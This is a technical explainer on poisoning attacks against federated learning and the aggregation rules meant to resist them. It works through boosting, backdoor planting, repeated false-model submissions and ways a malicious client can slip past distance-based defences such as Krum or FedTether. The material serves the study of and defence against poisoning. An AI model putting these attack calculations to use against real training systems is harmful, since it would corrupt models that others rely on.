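In the earlier example with three clients, B sends 1.6 for the first parameter with a weight of 1/4, and C sends 2.2 with a weight of 1/2, so together they contribute 0.4 + 1.1 = 1.5 to the average. To make the average 10, A has to contribute the remaining 8.5, so with its weight of 1/4 it sends 34. If A had been honest, the average would have been 2.1.

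If the server gives A less weight, A can compensate by sending a larger number. A weight of exactly zero would stop the attack, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the server would first have to identify the malicious client. The lemma doesn't cover rules such as the median or Multi-Krum, in which a submission's influence depends on how it compares with the others.

### Boosting

A real attacker rarely knows what the other clients will send, but near the end of training it hardly needs to. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, observe that as the global model converges, the honest updates start to cancel out. An attacker can then treat their sum as zero. If it holds a share a of the weight and wants to replace the global model w with a false model F, it sends

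w + (F − w)/a

This is called boosting. The attacker multiplies its update by 1/a, the server multiplies it by a, and the new global model is F plus whatever remains of the honest updates. In the three-client example, the false model is (10, 5) and the global model is (2, −1), as before.

| What A does | What A sends | New global model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the lemma, knowing what B and C sent | (34, 23.6) | (10, 5) |
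| Boosts its update, knowing only the global model | (34, 23) | (10, 4.85) |
| Sends the false model unchanged | (10, 5) | (4, 0.35) |

Boosting gets the first parameter exactly right because B's and C's updates to it happen to cancel. It misses the second by 0.15, the weighted sum of their updates to it.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that an attacker who doesn't know its weight can raise the boosting factor round by round and watch how the global model responds. They used boosting to plant a backdoor in a single round, making the model give wrong answers only to certain inputs. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, independently tested a similar attack with one malicious client among ten. That client trained the model to label one particular sandal as a sneaker, then multiplied its update by ten. After three rounds, the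 global model was highly confident in the wrong label but still learned to classify other images well. Multiplying the update worked much better than having the client's training account for the averaging.

An attacker that multiplies its update by too large a factor overshoots F. If the factor is λ and the honest clients propose no change, each round multiplies the difference between the global model and F by 1 − aλ. The global model lands exactly on F when λ = 1/a, and ends up further from F than it started when λ is more than 2/a. Cao and Gong note that an attacker can choose a large λ so that its updates still have an effect after averaging. If λ were a million and the attacker held 1% of the weight, the distance would grow about ten-thousandfold per round, which would ruin the model without turning it into F. An attacker who only wants damage can therefore pick any huge factor, but one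 who wants a particular fixed answer needs to know roughly how much weight it has.

### Sending the same model every round

Without boosting, a submission moves the honest average only a fraction of the way towards the attacker's model, equal to the attacker's share of the weight. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that averaging cancels most of an unboosted backdoor and that the global model quickly forgets the rest. Even when the server often picks the attacker, poisoning is very slow.

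But when an attacker submits the same false model every round, the pushes add up, and a toy model shows how far they take the global model. Let W* be the model that the honest clients would reach on their own. Suppose that one round of honest training takes the global model from W to

W* + r(W − W*)

where r, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance to W* that remains after the round. If r = 0.9, honest training covers a tenth of the distance each time. An attacker with a share a of the weight always sends F, so the server computes

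W′ = (1 − a)·[W* + r(W − W*)] + a·F

Subtracting W* from both sides gives

W′ − W* = (1 − a)r·(W − W*) + a·(F − W*)

The global model stops moving when W′ = W. Collecting the terms in W − W* then gives

W − W* = [a / (1 − (1 − a)r)]·(F − W*)

The global model settles at a point between W* and F, and the expression in square brackets is that point's distance from W* as a fraction of the distance from W* to F. The model settles there from any starting point because each round multiplies its distance from that point by (1 − a)r, which is less than one.

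Suppose the model has a single parameter, W* is 0, F is 100, a is 0.05 and r is 0.9. Starting from 0, the first average is 5. The honest clients bring this back to 4.5, and the next average is 9.3. The average after that is 12.9, and the averages eventually level off at 34.5. From then on, the honest clients pull the parameter back to 31.0 every round, and the attacker's 5% share of the average returns it to 34.5.

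| Attacker's share | r = 0.99 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

When honest training corrects half of the error each round, the attacker's influence is at most twice its share of the weight. When it corrects only 1%, an attacker with 5% of the weight moves the model 84% of the way to the false model. The difference comes from the denominator, which can also be written as a + (1 − a)(1 − r). The first term is the attacker's pull per round, and the second is the honest clients' correction. When the two are equal, the model settles halfway to the false model. For an attacker with 5% of the weight, this happens when honest training corrects about 5% of the error per round.

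A patient attacker also needs much less boosting. A client with 5% of the weight has to make its update 20 times as long to replace the global model in one round. To hold the global model at F in the long run with r = 0.99, it only needs to keep sending a model 1.19 times as far from W* as F is, because 0.84 × 1.19 is about one.

### How realistic the toy model is

For simple models, there is good reason to think that honest training shrinks the distance by a steady factor. *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) proves that federated averaging approaches a single resting point if each client's error is smooth and bowl-shaped, every step uses all of the client's data and the steps are small enough. Each round multiplies the squared distance to that point by at most (1 − γμ)ᴴ, where γ is the learning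 rate, μ is the smallest curvature of the bowl and H is the number of local steps. With γμ = 0.001, r, the factor for the distance itself, is at most 0.99 for 20 local steps and about 0.90 for 200. More local training therefore weakens a repeated attack, but when clients' data differ, it can also move the resting point away from the best model for all the clients together.

In a neural network, r varies by direction. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, derived how the effect of an attack fades after the attackers have left. Each local step shrinks the effect in directions where the error curves upwards and leaves it unchanged where the error is flat. In a flat direction r is 1, so the toy formula gives 1 for any attacker, however small its share. In their experiments, the effects of successful attacks lay almost entirely in flat directions, but those attacks were aimed at a few chosen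 inputs. Moving in a flat direction doesn't change the honest clients' error, so it can't by itself produce a model that gets nearly everything wrong. A constant-output attacker therefore has to move the global model in some directions where honest training counteracts the change.

The honest clients' correction may be weaker than the toy model assumes. In the formula it grows with the distance from W*, but under cross-entropy the gradient for a bias never exceeds one. Suppose the honest clients can move the model back by at most a distance c per round. An attacker with 5% of the weight in the average, submitting a false model F that is far enough away, can then hold the global model within 19c of F. At that distance, the attacker's 5% share pulls the model toward F by 0.95c per round, which cancels the most that the honest clients' 95% share can move it back. The attacker can therefore move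 the global model as far as it likes by choosing a more extreme F.

Many training schedules lower the learning rate over time, which brings r closer to 1 and can also help the attacker. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, studied networks without a server, in which each member averages its neighbours' values and then takes a gradient step on its own objective. They proved that if the steps shrink towards zero and one member never changes its value, the others all eventually converge to that value, provided that it can reach them through the network. This matches the toy model, in which the equilibrium moves to F as r approaches 1.

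The formula also assumes that the attacker takes part in every round. If the server picks the attacker at random in a fraction q of the rounds, the average position of the global model follows the same formula with qa in place of a. For one phone among a million, with 1,000 phones in each round, qa is one in a million. Even with r = 0.99, the phone moves the model only a ten-thousandth of the way to F on average. For one attacker among ten hospitals that all take part in every round, qa is 10%. A single run can differ from the average, however. Cao and Gong point out that a malicious client can do substantial damage if the server happens to pick it near the end, when little training is left to repair the model.

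Finally, a model's distance from a good classifier does not determine its accuracy. One halfway to a constant classifier may still classify well, or it may already fail on nearly everything.

### One attacker against 19 honest clients

Shalom and colleagues ran the constant-output attack on MNIST without any defence. They divided the 60,000 training images equally among 5, 10 or 20 clients, one of which was malicious. The attacker blended a false model that always output 9 with an honest model, as described in the previous section. The attack took longer with more honest clients, but it succeeded even against 19. The comparison between the three network sizes comes from a single experiment, but they repeated the five-client attack 100 times with different random splits of the data.

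An attacker with a 5% share can move the averaged model far only if the honest clients correct it slowly. They may do so here because of how the experiment divides the data. Splitting the 60,000 images among five clients gives each 12,000, while splitting them among 20 gives each only 3,000. If every client makes the same number of passes over its data in each round, an honest client among 20 takes a quarter as many training steps as one among five. In that case, adding clients reduces the attacker's pull and the honest correction in about the same proportion, so the equilibrium hardly moves.

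Suppose r is 0.9 with five clients. Half as many steps give r = 0.95 with ten clients, and a quarter as many give 0.97 with 20. If an attacker sent F from the start, the global model would settle 71%, 68% and 67% of the way to F, respectively. It would take about two, four and nine rounds to cover half the distance to that equilibrium. This fits an attack that slows down as clients are added but still succeeds. Shalom and colleagues didn't measure r, so the calculation is a possible explanation rather than a test of the toy model.

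Their attacker started gradually, so it was also slower than one that sends F from the start, though the end result is the same. In the network of 20, the false model made up only 2.5% of the average in round 3 and 4% in round 24, and its share approached 5% after that.

### Harm and exposure

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, worked out the damage for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. In their Theorem 1, malicious clients with a share a of the weight add a deviation ψ to their honest submissions. On average, this changes the model that a client trains in the next round by

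a·(E[ψ] − E[η·Σ⟨ψ, xᵢ⟩xᵢ])

Here E denotes an average over the randomness, η is the learning rate, the sum runs over the examples xᵢ in the client's batch, and ⟨ψ, xᵢ⟩ is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The paper omits the proof, which is short. Averaging shifts the global model, and therefore the starting point for training, by aψ. In linear regression, this shift changes the gradient by Σ⟨aψ, xᵢ⟩xᵢ, and the training step subtracts η times that change.

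With one input per example, the expression becomes a·ψ·(1 − η·Σxᵢ²). If the attackers' share of the weight a is 0.3, the deviation ψ is 1 and η·Σxᵢ² is 0.1, the shift is 0.3 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.27, where 0.9 is the toy model's r for a single step. The damage therefore grows with the attackers' share times the deviation, less what honest training corrects.

The theorem describes only the average shift, not the variance that random noise adds. In simulations by Li and colleagues with logistic regression, a simple classifier, accuracy fell as the attackers' share rose to 50%. For the same share, attackers who reversed the sign of their updates did more harm than those who added noise. That makes sense, because reversing an update u amounts to adding −2u, which works against training in every round. When the attackers hold half the weight and the honest updates are alike, training stops.

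Li and colleagues conclude that, under averaging, a small deviation does little damage, and one large enough to do real damage makes the submission stand out. A repeated attack may need only a modest push each round while the global model is still moving, but it needs a much larger one to hold the model in place. Once the model has stopped moving, the weighted updates must add up to zero, so an attacker with 5% of the weight has to send an update 19 times as long as the average honest update, in the opposite direction.

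This exposes the attacker only if the honest updates are close to their average. When clients' data differ, their updates can be long and still cancel out. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove an extreme version of this for problems with a single unknown number, where each member's objective can be any convex function with bounded slope. If an algorithm always finds the best overall answer when everyone is honest, one adversary can undetectably make it produce any other answer. The adversary behaves like an honest member with a different objective, and nobody can rule out that it is one.

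A poisoner who can only change labels may not be able to deviate very far. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) study clients that have wrong labels but otherwise train as instructed. If these clients' gradients stay within a distance A of the true gradient, plain averaging leaves a lasting error of order (aA)², measured by the squared length of the gradient. Peng, Li and colleagues prove that softmax regression has such a limit on the distance, whatever fraction of the labels is wrong. The limit doesn't apply to a client that writes its own parameters, by raising a bias or sending 100 for every parameter.

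One experiment used softmax regression on MNIST with ten clients, one of which had reversed the order of its labels. Plain averaging was clearly less accurate than the rules designed to resist outliers when the clients held similar data, but it was the most accurate method when each client held images of only one digit.

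## How bad submissions stand out among the parameters

A client that writes its own parameters can deviate by any amount, but the server can measure the deviation. The server can treat each update as an arrow from the old global model to the client's version and compare the arrows' lengths and directions.

### The length of random noise

The length of an update with entries u₁, …, u_d is

|u| = √(u₁² + … + u_d²)

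By Pythagoras's theorem in d dimensions, the length of a submission is the square root of the sum of its d squared entries. If a client draws every entry at random with mean zero and standard deviation s, each square is s² on average, so the squares add up to about d·s² and the length is about s·√d. With many parameters, large and small draws even out and the length hardly varies.

The digit-reading network of Shalom and colleagues has 1,199,882 parameters, and the square root of that number is about 1,095. Noise with s = 0.05 therefore has a length of about 55, give or take 0.04. The length of an honest update depends on the learning rate and the amount of local training. If training changes a typical parameter by 0.01, an honest update would have a length of about 11, a fifth that of the noise.

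A single entry of the noise need not look odd. If honest changes follow a bell curve, the largest of d changes is about √(2 ln d) times the typical one. For this network, the largest is 5.3 times the typical change, or 0.053, so an honest update may well contain a change of 0.05 somewhere, which is the typical size of an entry in the noise.

| Submission, as an update to this network | Length | Largest change to one parameter |
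|---|---|---|
| Honest update | 11 | 0.05 |
| Noise with s = 0.05 | 55 | 0.26 |
| Noise with s = 1 | 1,095 | 5.3 |
| Noise with s = 200 | 219,000 | 1,060 |
| 100 in every entry | 110,000 | 100 |
| Honest update with 5 added to one bias | 12 | 5 |

If a client sends random numbers r as its whole model instead of building on the global model w, its update is r − w, and w adds to the update's length. For example, if r and w are unrelated and each has a length of about 55, the update has a length of about 78. This extra length exposes a faulty client that uploads freshly initialised parameters, even though each parameter has an ordinary size.

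### The direction of random noise

The server can compare the directions of two updates using the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 if the updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

In a million dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to a given one, whereas in two dimensions it can make any angle. Suppose u is an honest update with d parameters and ε is random noise with standard deviation s in each parameter. The products uᵢεᵢ are as often negative as positive, and their sum has a standard deviation of s·|u|. Dividing by the lengths |u| and s·√d gives a typical cosine of 1/√d. For the network above, that is 0.0009, or an angle about 0.05° from perpendicular.

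A free-rider can choose s so that its noise is as long as an honest update, but it cannot match the direction without training or copying someone who has. How much this helps the server depends on how well the honest clients agree. Each honest update consists of a part that all of them share, g, and a remainder that differs from client to client, the scatter. If the clients' scatters are unrelated to g and to each other, the cosine between two honest updates is

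|g|² / (|g|² + |scatter|²)

When the shared part g and the scatter are equally long, the cosine between two honest updates is 0.5 and the angle is 60 degrees, which is easy to tell from the 90 degrees expected with noise. When the scatter is ten times as long as g, the angle is 89.4 degrees, so honest updates are almost as unrelated to each other as they are to noise. The shared part shrinks as training converges, and the scatter grows when clients' data are non-IID.

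### The pull needed to hold a model still

To hold the global model still, an attacker with 5% of the weight has to send updates 19 times as long as the mean honest one. That is one case of a general rule. Suppose that f of N equally weighted clients are malicious, that h is the mean honest update and that a is the mean malicious one. If the global model has stopped moving, the updates add up to zero:

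(N − f)·h + f·a = 0

so

a = −((N − f)/f)·h

The malicious updates must therefore point away from the mean honest update and be (N − f)/f times as long on average. Some can be shorter if others are longer, but the attackers cannot reduce the total length. When the model stopped changing in the earlier toy example, the attacker's update was 65.5 and the mean honest update was −3.45.

The factor is 9 when one client in ten is an attacker, 4 for one in five, and about 2.3 for six in 20. When half the clients are attackers, the factor is 1. The server then receives two groups of updates that are equal in size and opposite in direction, and it cannot tell from the values alone which group is honest. The rule does not apply to fresh random noise, which never holds the model at a fixed point.

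However, individual honest updates may be much longer than their mean. If the scatter is ten times as long as the shared part, each honest update is about ten times as long as the mean. A lone attacker among 20 participants then sends an update less than twice as long as any honest one, at an angle of about 96 degrees to a typical honest update. If the scatter is more than 19 times as long as the shared part, the attacker's update isn't the longest.

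### Two ways to measure distance

The attacks described so far change nearly every parameter. A client that raises one bias changes only that parameter, and whether the server detects the change depends on how it measures distance.

Suppose that honest updates to the same network scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each parameter. The Euclidean distance between an honest update and the mean (the length of their difference) is then about 11. If a client trains honestly but adds 5 to the bias for the digit 9, its squared distance rises from about 120 to 145, so its distance rises only from about 11 to 12. But the deviation of 5 is more than 90 times the largest honest deviation in any one parameter, which is about 0.053.

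The change is hard to see in the Euclidean distance, which also includes 1.2 million small deviations of the kind found in honest submissions. The same change is much easier to see in smaller models.

| Model | Parameters | Honest distance | Distance with 5 added to one bias | 5 compared with the largest honest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression on MNIST | 7,850 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 118 times |
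| Digit network of McMahan and colleagues | 199,210 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 101 times |
| Digit network of Shalom and colleagues | 1,199,882 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 94 times |

Real clients have different amounts of data and take different numbers of training steps, so their distances can easily vary by more than a tenth. If every deviation were an independent draw from a bell curve, honest distances would vary so little that even a distance of 12 would stand out.

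Shalom and colleagues build their detector on the largest deviation in a single parameter. Sinha and colleagues combine both measures in a "peak ratio". They take the difference v between a submission and the median of all submissions, and compute

R = √d · (largest entry of v) / |v|

R is about √(2 ln d) for Gaussian noise and √d for a change to a single parameter. In the raised-bias example, R is about 455, compared with 5.3 for an honest client. The paper's threshold is 2.5 times √(2 ln d), or about 13 for this network.

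The peak ratio cannot catch random noise, however large, because the largest entry and the length grow in proportion, so noise with s = 200 also scores 5.3. Sinha and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which each participant runs the remaining models on its own data and averages only those with the lowest error. When the attackers in their tests sent the mean of the honest models with a large shift in one parameter, the screen kept the attackers' share of the average to about 2%.

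Training on a single label can get past both measures, since it makes only small changes.

### Averages that resist outliers

The server doesn't have to decide who is malicious. It can replace the average with a rule that a minority of extreme submissions cannot move far. The best-known rules work as follows:

- **Coordinate-wise median.** For each parameter, the server sorts the clients' values and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if the number of clients is even.
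- **Trimmed mean.** For each parameter, the server sorts the values, discards the k highest and the k lowest, and averages the rest.
- **Krum.** The server allows for f malicious clients out of N. For each submission, it finds the N − f − 2 nearest others and adds up the squared Euclidean distances to them. The submission with the lowest total becomes the new model or update.
- **Multi-Krum.** The server averages several submissions that do well under Krum instead of keeping only one.

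Blanchard and colleagues invented Krum, a rule that ignores each submission's most distant neighbours when the server chooses between submissions. They explain that if the server chose the submission closest to all the others, two attackers could cheat it. One would send a submission far from the rest, which would pull the centre of all the submissions towards it, and the other would send that centre and be chosen.

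Blanchard and colleagues' version of Multi-Krum picks one submission by Krum, removes it and repeats the process on the rest. Another version needs less computation because it scores the submissions only once and averages those with the best scores. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether their guarantee holds for this second version.

Suppose seven clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 50 and 60 for one parameter, and the last two are malicious. The mean of the five honest values is 1.02.

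| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | 16.4 |
| Median | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, one value from each end | 10.9 |
| Trimmed mean, two values from each end | 1.17 |
| Krum with f = 2 | 0.9 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging the five best scores | 1.02 |

The trimmed mean fails if the server trims too little. Trimming one value from each end removes the malicious 60 and a harmless 0.7, but leaves the malicious 50. To be safe against any attack, the server has to trim as many values from each end as there are attackers.

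The median needs no such setting. Xie and colleagues prove that it lies between the lowest and highest honest values whenever fewer than half of the clients are malicious. With an odd number of clients, fewer than half of the values lie on either side of the median, so the honest majority cannot all be on one side.

An attacker can still move the median within the honest range, but independent noise is a poor way to do it. If six of 20 clients send huge random numbers, about three of them typically land on each side of the honest values for a given parameter, and the median stays where it was. If all six land on the same side, the median moves to between the tenth and eleventh of the 14 honest values, a little over half a standard deviation from the honest mean. If that happens for every one of 1.2 million parameters, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, the combined shift has a length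 of about 6. This may be why Cao and Gong found that pulling the global model towards one fixed model did far more harm than sending fresh noise when the server used a robust average.

### Where Krum can choose the attacker

Krum compares whole submissions by Euclidean distance, so it can miss a large change to a single parameter. It can even select the submission that contains the change.

If the scatter is again 0.01 and the component shared by all honest updates has length 3, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 240, because each contributes 120 from its own scatter. Suppose a malicious client skips training and returns the global model with 5 added to one bias. Its squared distance to an honest update is about 9 + 120 + 25 = 154. Because it is closer to every honest update than they are to each other, Krum gives it the lowest score and adopts it as the new global model.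 The bias then rises by the full 5 instead of one client's share of it. A client that returned the global model unchanged would also be selected, and training would stall. The coordinate-wise median would keep the bias within the honest range.

This is consistent with the guarantee that Blanchard and colleagues prove for Krum, which applies only when honest clients agree closely. With 20 clients and one attacker, their formula requires the shared part to be at least 6.5 times as long as the scatter, but in the example it is about a quarter as long. Larger batches reduce the scatter, but the shared part shrinks near the end of training, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that the model reaches a region where the error is almost flat.

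### Early tests against noise

Xie and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST while six of 20 machines submitted random noise. They trained for 500 rounds and repeated the experiment ten times. Going by its layer sizes, the network had 118,282 parameters, so noise with a standard deviation of 200 per parameter produced vectors with a Euclidean length of about 69,000.

Plain averaging failed, but every alternative worked. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the submissions, performed as if there were no attack. So did a rule that averages, for each parameter, the values nearest the median. Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median learned slightly more slowly. Krum was among the slowest, with or without the attack, because it uses only one machine's gradient per round. Even the medoid, the submission with the smallest total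 distance to the others, remained effective, although it has no guarantee against malicious machines. Xie and colleagues attribute its success to the weakness of the attack.

Under the stronger "omniscient" attack, which reverses and enlarges the honest gradients, both medians converged to bad solutions, while Multi-Krum still did well. In another test, the researchers flipped bits in the value from one of the 20 machines for each of the first 1,000 parameters, as a faulty connection might. The coordinate-wise median coped because only one value in 20 was wrong for any parameter. But Krum and Multi-Krum got stuck, whatever number of attackers the researchers set, because every machine's gradient contained some corrupted values.

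Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning*, tested rules for combining gradients from 50 machines, using noise with standard deviations of 0.1, 1 and 200. Every rule except plain averaging withstood noise from fewer than 30% of the machines. Krum did best when the noise was far from the honest gradients, but hardly converged when the malicious gradients resembled honest ones. The median and their own rule, which averages the gradients nearest the median, still converged in that case.

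### Boosted random models on three datasets

*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) compared the rules under a more damaging attack. The malicious clients used the global model to infer a range from −R to R, drew every parameter at random from that range, and boosted the result. A lone attacker used the full boosting factor, while multiple attackers split it. The datasets were handwritten digits grouped by writer, pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10. For the last two, each client had only some of the classes.

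These are the accuracies with five malicious clients among the 30 in each round:

| Rule | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg without an attack | 96.5% | 87.1% | 83.5% |
| FedAvg | 9.9% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Median | 93.5% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Krum | 86.5% | 74.5% | 71.6% |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 5 | 92.2% | 83.4% | 81.1% |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 20 | 95.7% | 87.5% | 84.8% |
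| Bulyan with f = 1 | 9.9% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Bulyan with f = 5 | 93.7% | 86.9% | 84.1% |

With FedAvg, the attack left the model no better than guessing. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues compare the result to a classifier that always predicts the most frequent label, which fits the fact that random networks tend to favour one class. On CIFAR-10, the median did better under attack than FedAvg did without one, so differences of two or three points between the rules that withstood the attack probably mean little.

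The trimmed mean had worked against a single attacker, with accuracies of 95.3%, 87.5% and 86.0%, but against five it was no better than FedAvg. It probably trimmed too few values, as in the example with seven clients. The trimmed mean handles independent noise slightly better than a coordinated attack, because the attackers' values fall on both sides. But if the server trims three values from each end and there are five attackers, at least four of their values land on the same side in three eighths of the parameters, so a lot of noise remains in a large network.

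Bulyan, a two-stage rule, failed in a similar way. In its usual form, the server first selects N − 2f submissions by repeated Krum. For each parameter, it then discards the 2f selected values furthest from the median and averages the rest. With 30 clients, 25 of them honest, and f = 1, the server selects 28 submissions, so at least three are malicious. The second stage removes only two values per parameter, which leaves at least one malicious value in each average. With f = 5, the server selects only 20 submissions, and all of them can be honest.

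Bulyan with f = 5 also withstood ten attackers among 50 clients, twice the number it allowed for, because it selected 40 submissions and exactly 40 were honest. However, with f = 1 and a single attacker, Bulyan scored 95.9% on the digits and 85.2% on CIFAR-10 but 9.9% on the clothing, even though f matched the number of attackers. The survey's explanation that Bulyan filtered out too few clients doesn't account for this result.

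A server that relies on these rules therefore has to guess how many attackers there are. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* points out that Krum and Multi-Krum need this number in advance. Tests often provide this information. In *FedGreed*, for example, Multi-Krum averages exactly as many submissions as there are honest clients, a number no real server would know.

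### Results from 2026

Newer experiments show the same division between the rules. In *FedTether*, Al-Masri (2026) trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients whose data differed. Three of them replaced their updates with large Gaussian noise. Accuracy after 25 rounds, averaged over five runs, was 9.4% with FedAvg and 9.6% with the trimmed mean, but 71.3% with the median and 72.6% with both Multi-Krum and the geometric median. Multi-Krum again received the true number of attackers.

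Al-Masri attributes the trimmed mean's failure to large updates that dominate the values left after a symmetric trim. With three attackers, trimming one value from each end leaves at least one malicious value in every parameter, because at least two of the three must lie on the same side. Trimming two from each end still leaves one in about a quarter of the parameters.

The ranking reversed when the same three clients made small changes designed to stay within the spread of honest updates. FedAvg then reached 68.1%, the median 49.2% and Multi-Krum 38.7%. A rule that works well against noise may therefore do badly against a careful attacker.

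With very few clients, even the median can fail. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics (2026)*, two of four clients mounted a coordinated attack. The median of four values is the average of the middle two, and so is the trimmed mean after dropping the highest and lowest values. Both rules therefore gave a prediction error of 84.03, the same as plain averaging. With six clients the two rules differ, and the median reduced the error to 37.3 while the trimmed mean stayed at 84.0.

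When attackers are in the majority, the server needs a standard of comparison that doesn't come from the clients. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the server train on a small vetted dataset to get a reference direction. The server scores each update by c·(1 − cosine), using the cosine of the angle between the update and the reference, with the constant c set to 0.5. An update in the reference direction scores 0, random noise at roughly right angles to it scores about 0.5, and an update in the opposite direction scores 1. The server then adjusts each update's length and pulls it towards the reference, more strongly if the score is higher.

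In one test, the malicious clients multiplied their honest updates by a random number with mean zero. This attack differs from sending random entries because it only changes an update's length and, half the time, reverses its direction. With 30% of the clients malicious, methods based on the geometric median performed nearly as well as the new method, which uses a reference direction. With 60% malicious, the median-based methods deteriorated severely, while the new method still converged.

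Al-Masri's own method, FedTether, uses only the clients' updates. The server computes each update's squared Euclidean distance from the coordinate-wise median and subtracts the median of these distances. It then divides the result by a measure of the distances' spread to get a score, never letting that measure fall below half the median distance. An update keeps its full weight if its score is at most 3, and its weight falls exponentially as the score rises above 3. In Al-Masri's test with noise, FedTether reached between 72% and 73%, about the same as Multi-Krum, without needing to know the number of attackers.

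For the 1.2-million-parameter network with a scatter of 0.01, the median squared distance is about 120, so the spread is at least 60. Noise with s = 0.05 has a squared distance of about 3,000 and a score of up to 48, which would reduce its weight to almost nothing. Adding 5 to one bias gives a score of at most 0.4. Al-Masri argues that an update within the limit can do only bounded harm, because its distance is comparable to that of an unusual honest client. But an attacker can put into one parameter all the distance that an honest client spreads over a million. By this calculation, a client could add 13 to the bias for the digit 9 and keep its full weight, even if its model then classified nearly every image as a 9.

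## How bad submissions stand out in their predictions

A client that adds 13 to the bias for the digit 9 may pass a check on distances, but running its model on a few pictures of other digits will immediately reveal the problem. A server with a validation set can run this test on every submission. If a client sends an update instead of a full model, the server first adds the update to the global model.

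### What the server can measure

For each example x, a classifier with C classes gives probabilities p₁(x), …, p_C(x) that add up to one, and answers with the most probable class. Given M labelled examples, where y is the correct class of x, the server can compute:

- the accuracy, which is the number of correct answers divided by M
- the accuracy on class k, which is the number of correct answers on examples of that class divided by the number of such examples
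- the cross-entropy loss, L = −(1/M)·Σ ln p_y(x), which is high when the model gives the correct classes little probability
- the class histogram q₁, …, q_C, where q_k is the share of the examples that the model assigns to class k
- the entropy of the histogram, H = −Σ q_k·ln q_k
- the average entropy of a single prediction, E = −(1/M)·Σₓ Σ_k p_k(x)·ln p_k(x)

Only the accuracies and the loss require labels. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread across classes. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and for ten classes it ranges from 0, when everything falls in one class, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when all ten have equal shares.

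Suppose the validation set has 100 images, ten of each digit, and the server runs four models on them. The honest model is right on 90 images, always gives its answer a probability of 0.9, and predicts each digit ten times. The constant model is the honest model with 13 added to the bias for 9. The random model has small weights, so its probabilities are all close to 0.1, but slight differences favour one digit, as they often do in ReLU networks. Every parameter in the same-value model is 100.

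| Model | Accuracy | Loss | Share of the commonest answer | Histogram entropy H | Prediction entropy E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 0.54 | 10% | 2.30 | 0.54 |
| Random | about 10% | about 2.3 | 82% | 0.87 | about 2.3 |
| Constant | 10% | 8.2 | 100% | 0 | 0.002 |
| Same-value | 10% | 2.30 | 100% | 0 | 2.30 |

Accuracy separates the honest model from the other three. The constant model has by far the highest loss because it is confidently wrong on 90 of the images, giving the correct digit a probability of at most 0.0002. The same-value model gives every digit the same probability, so its loss is exactly ln 10 and its answer depends on how ties are broken.

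### Confident and uncertain models

The entropy H is low when a model keeps giving the same answer, and the entropy E is low when each prediction is confident. An honest model should have a high H and a low E. A confident constant model also has a low E, so a filter that rejects only models with a high E will accept it.

*Sageflow* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2021) uses such a filter, rejecting every submission whose E is above a threshold. A threshold of 1 would remove the random and same-value models in the table and keep the honest and constant ones. Park and colleagues note that entropy may not help when an attacker biases the model towards particular classes. The server therefore also weights each remaining submission by nₖ/L^δ, where nₖ is the client's number of examples and δ controls how strongly the loss L counts.

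With δ = 1, the constant model in the table gets about a fifteenth of an honest model's weight. If one client in ten sends it, its share of the average drops from 10% to 0.7%, and the bias for 9 in the global model rises by about 0.1 instead of 1.3. Honest clients' training can probably undo an increase of 0.1.

Park and colleagues tested Sageflow with 100 clients, each holding two classes of images. The server picked 20 clients per round, a fifth of them malicious, and held 2% of the training data. Malicious clients multiplied their trained models by −0.1, which makes all the scores small and the predictions uncertain. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 10.0% with plain averaging, 16.4% with the geometric median and 65.5% with Sageflow. On MNIST, accuracy was 22.2%, 95.9% and 97.6%, respectively.

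Zeno+, an earlier method that filters by loss alone, also ended at 10.0% on CIFAR-10. Park and colleagues explain that loss doesn't distinguish these malicious models from honest ones early in training. A model that gives every class about the same probability has a loss near 2.30 on any image, but an honest client's model trained on only two classes can be confidently wrong about the other eight and have a higher loss.

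None of these experiments used a constant-output attack. The closest was a label-flipping attack that moved every label up by one. Against it, Sageflow reached 64.5% on CIFAR-10 and the geometric median reached 65.0%.

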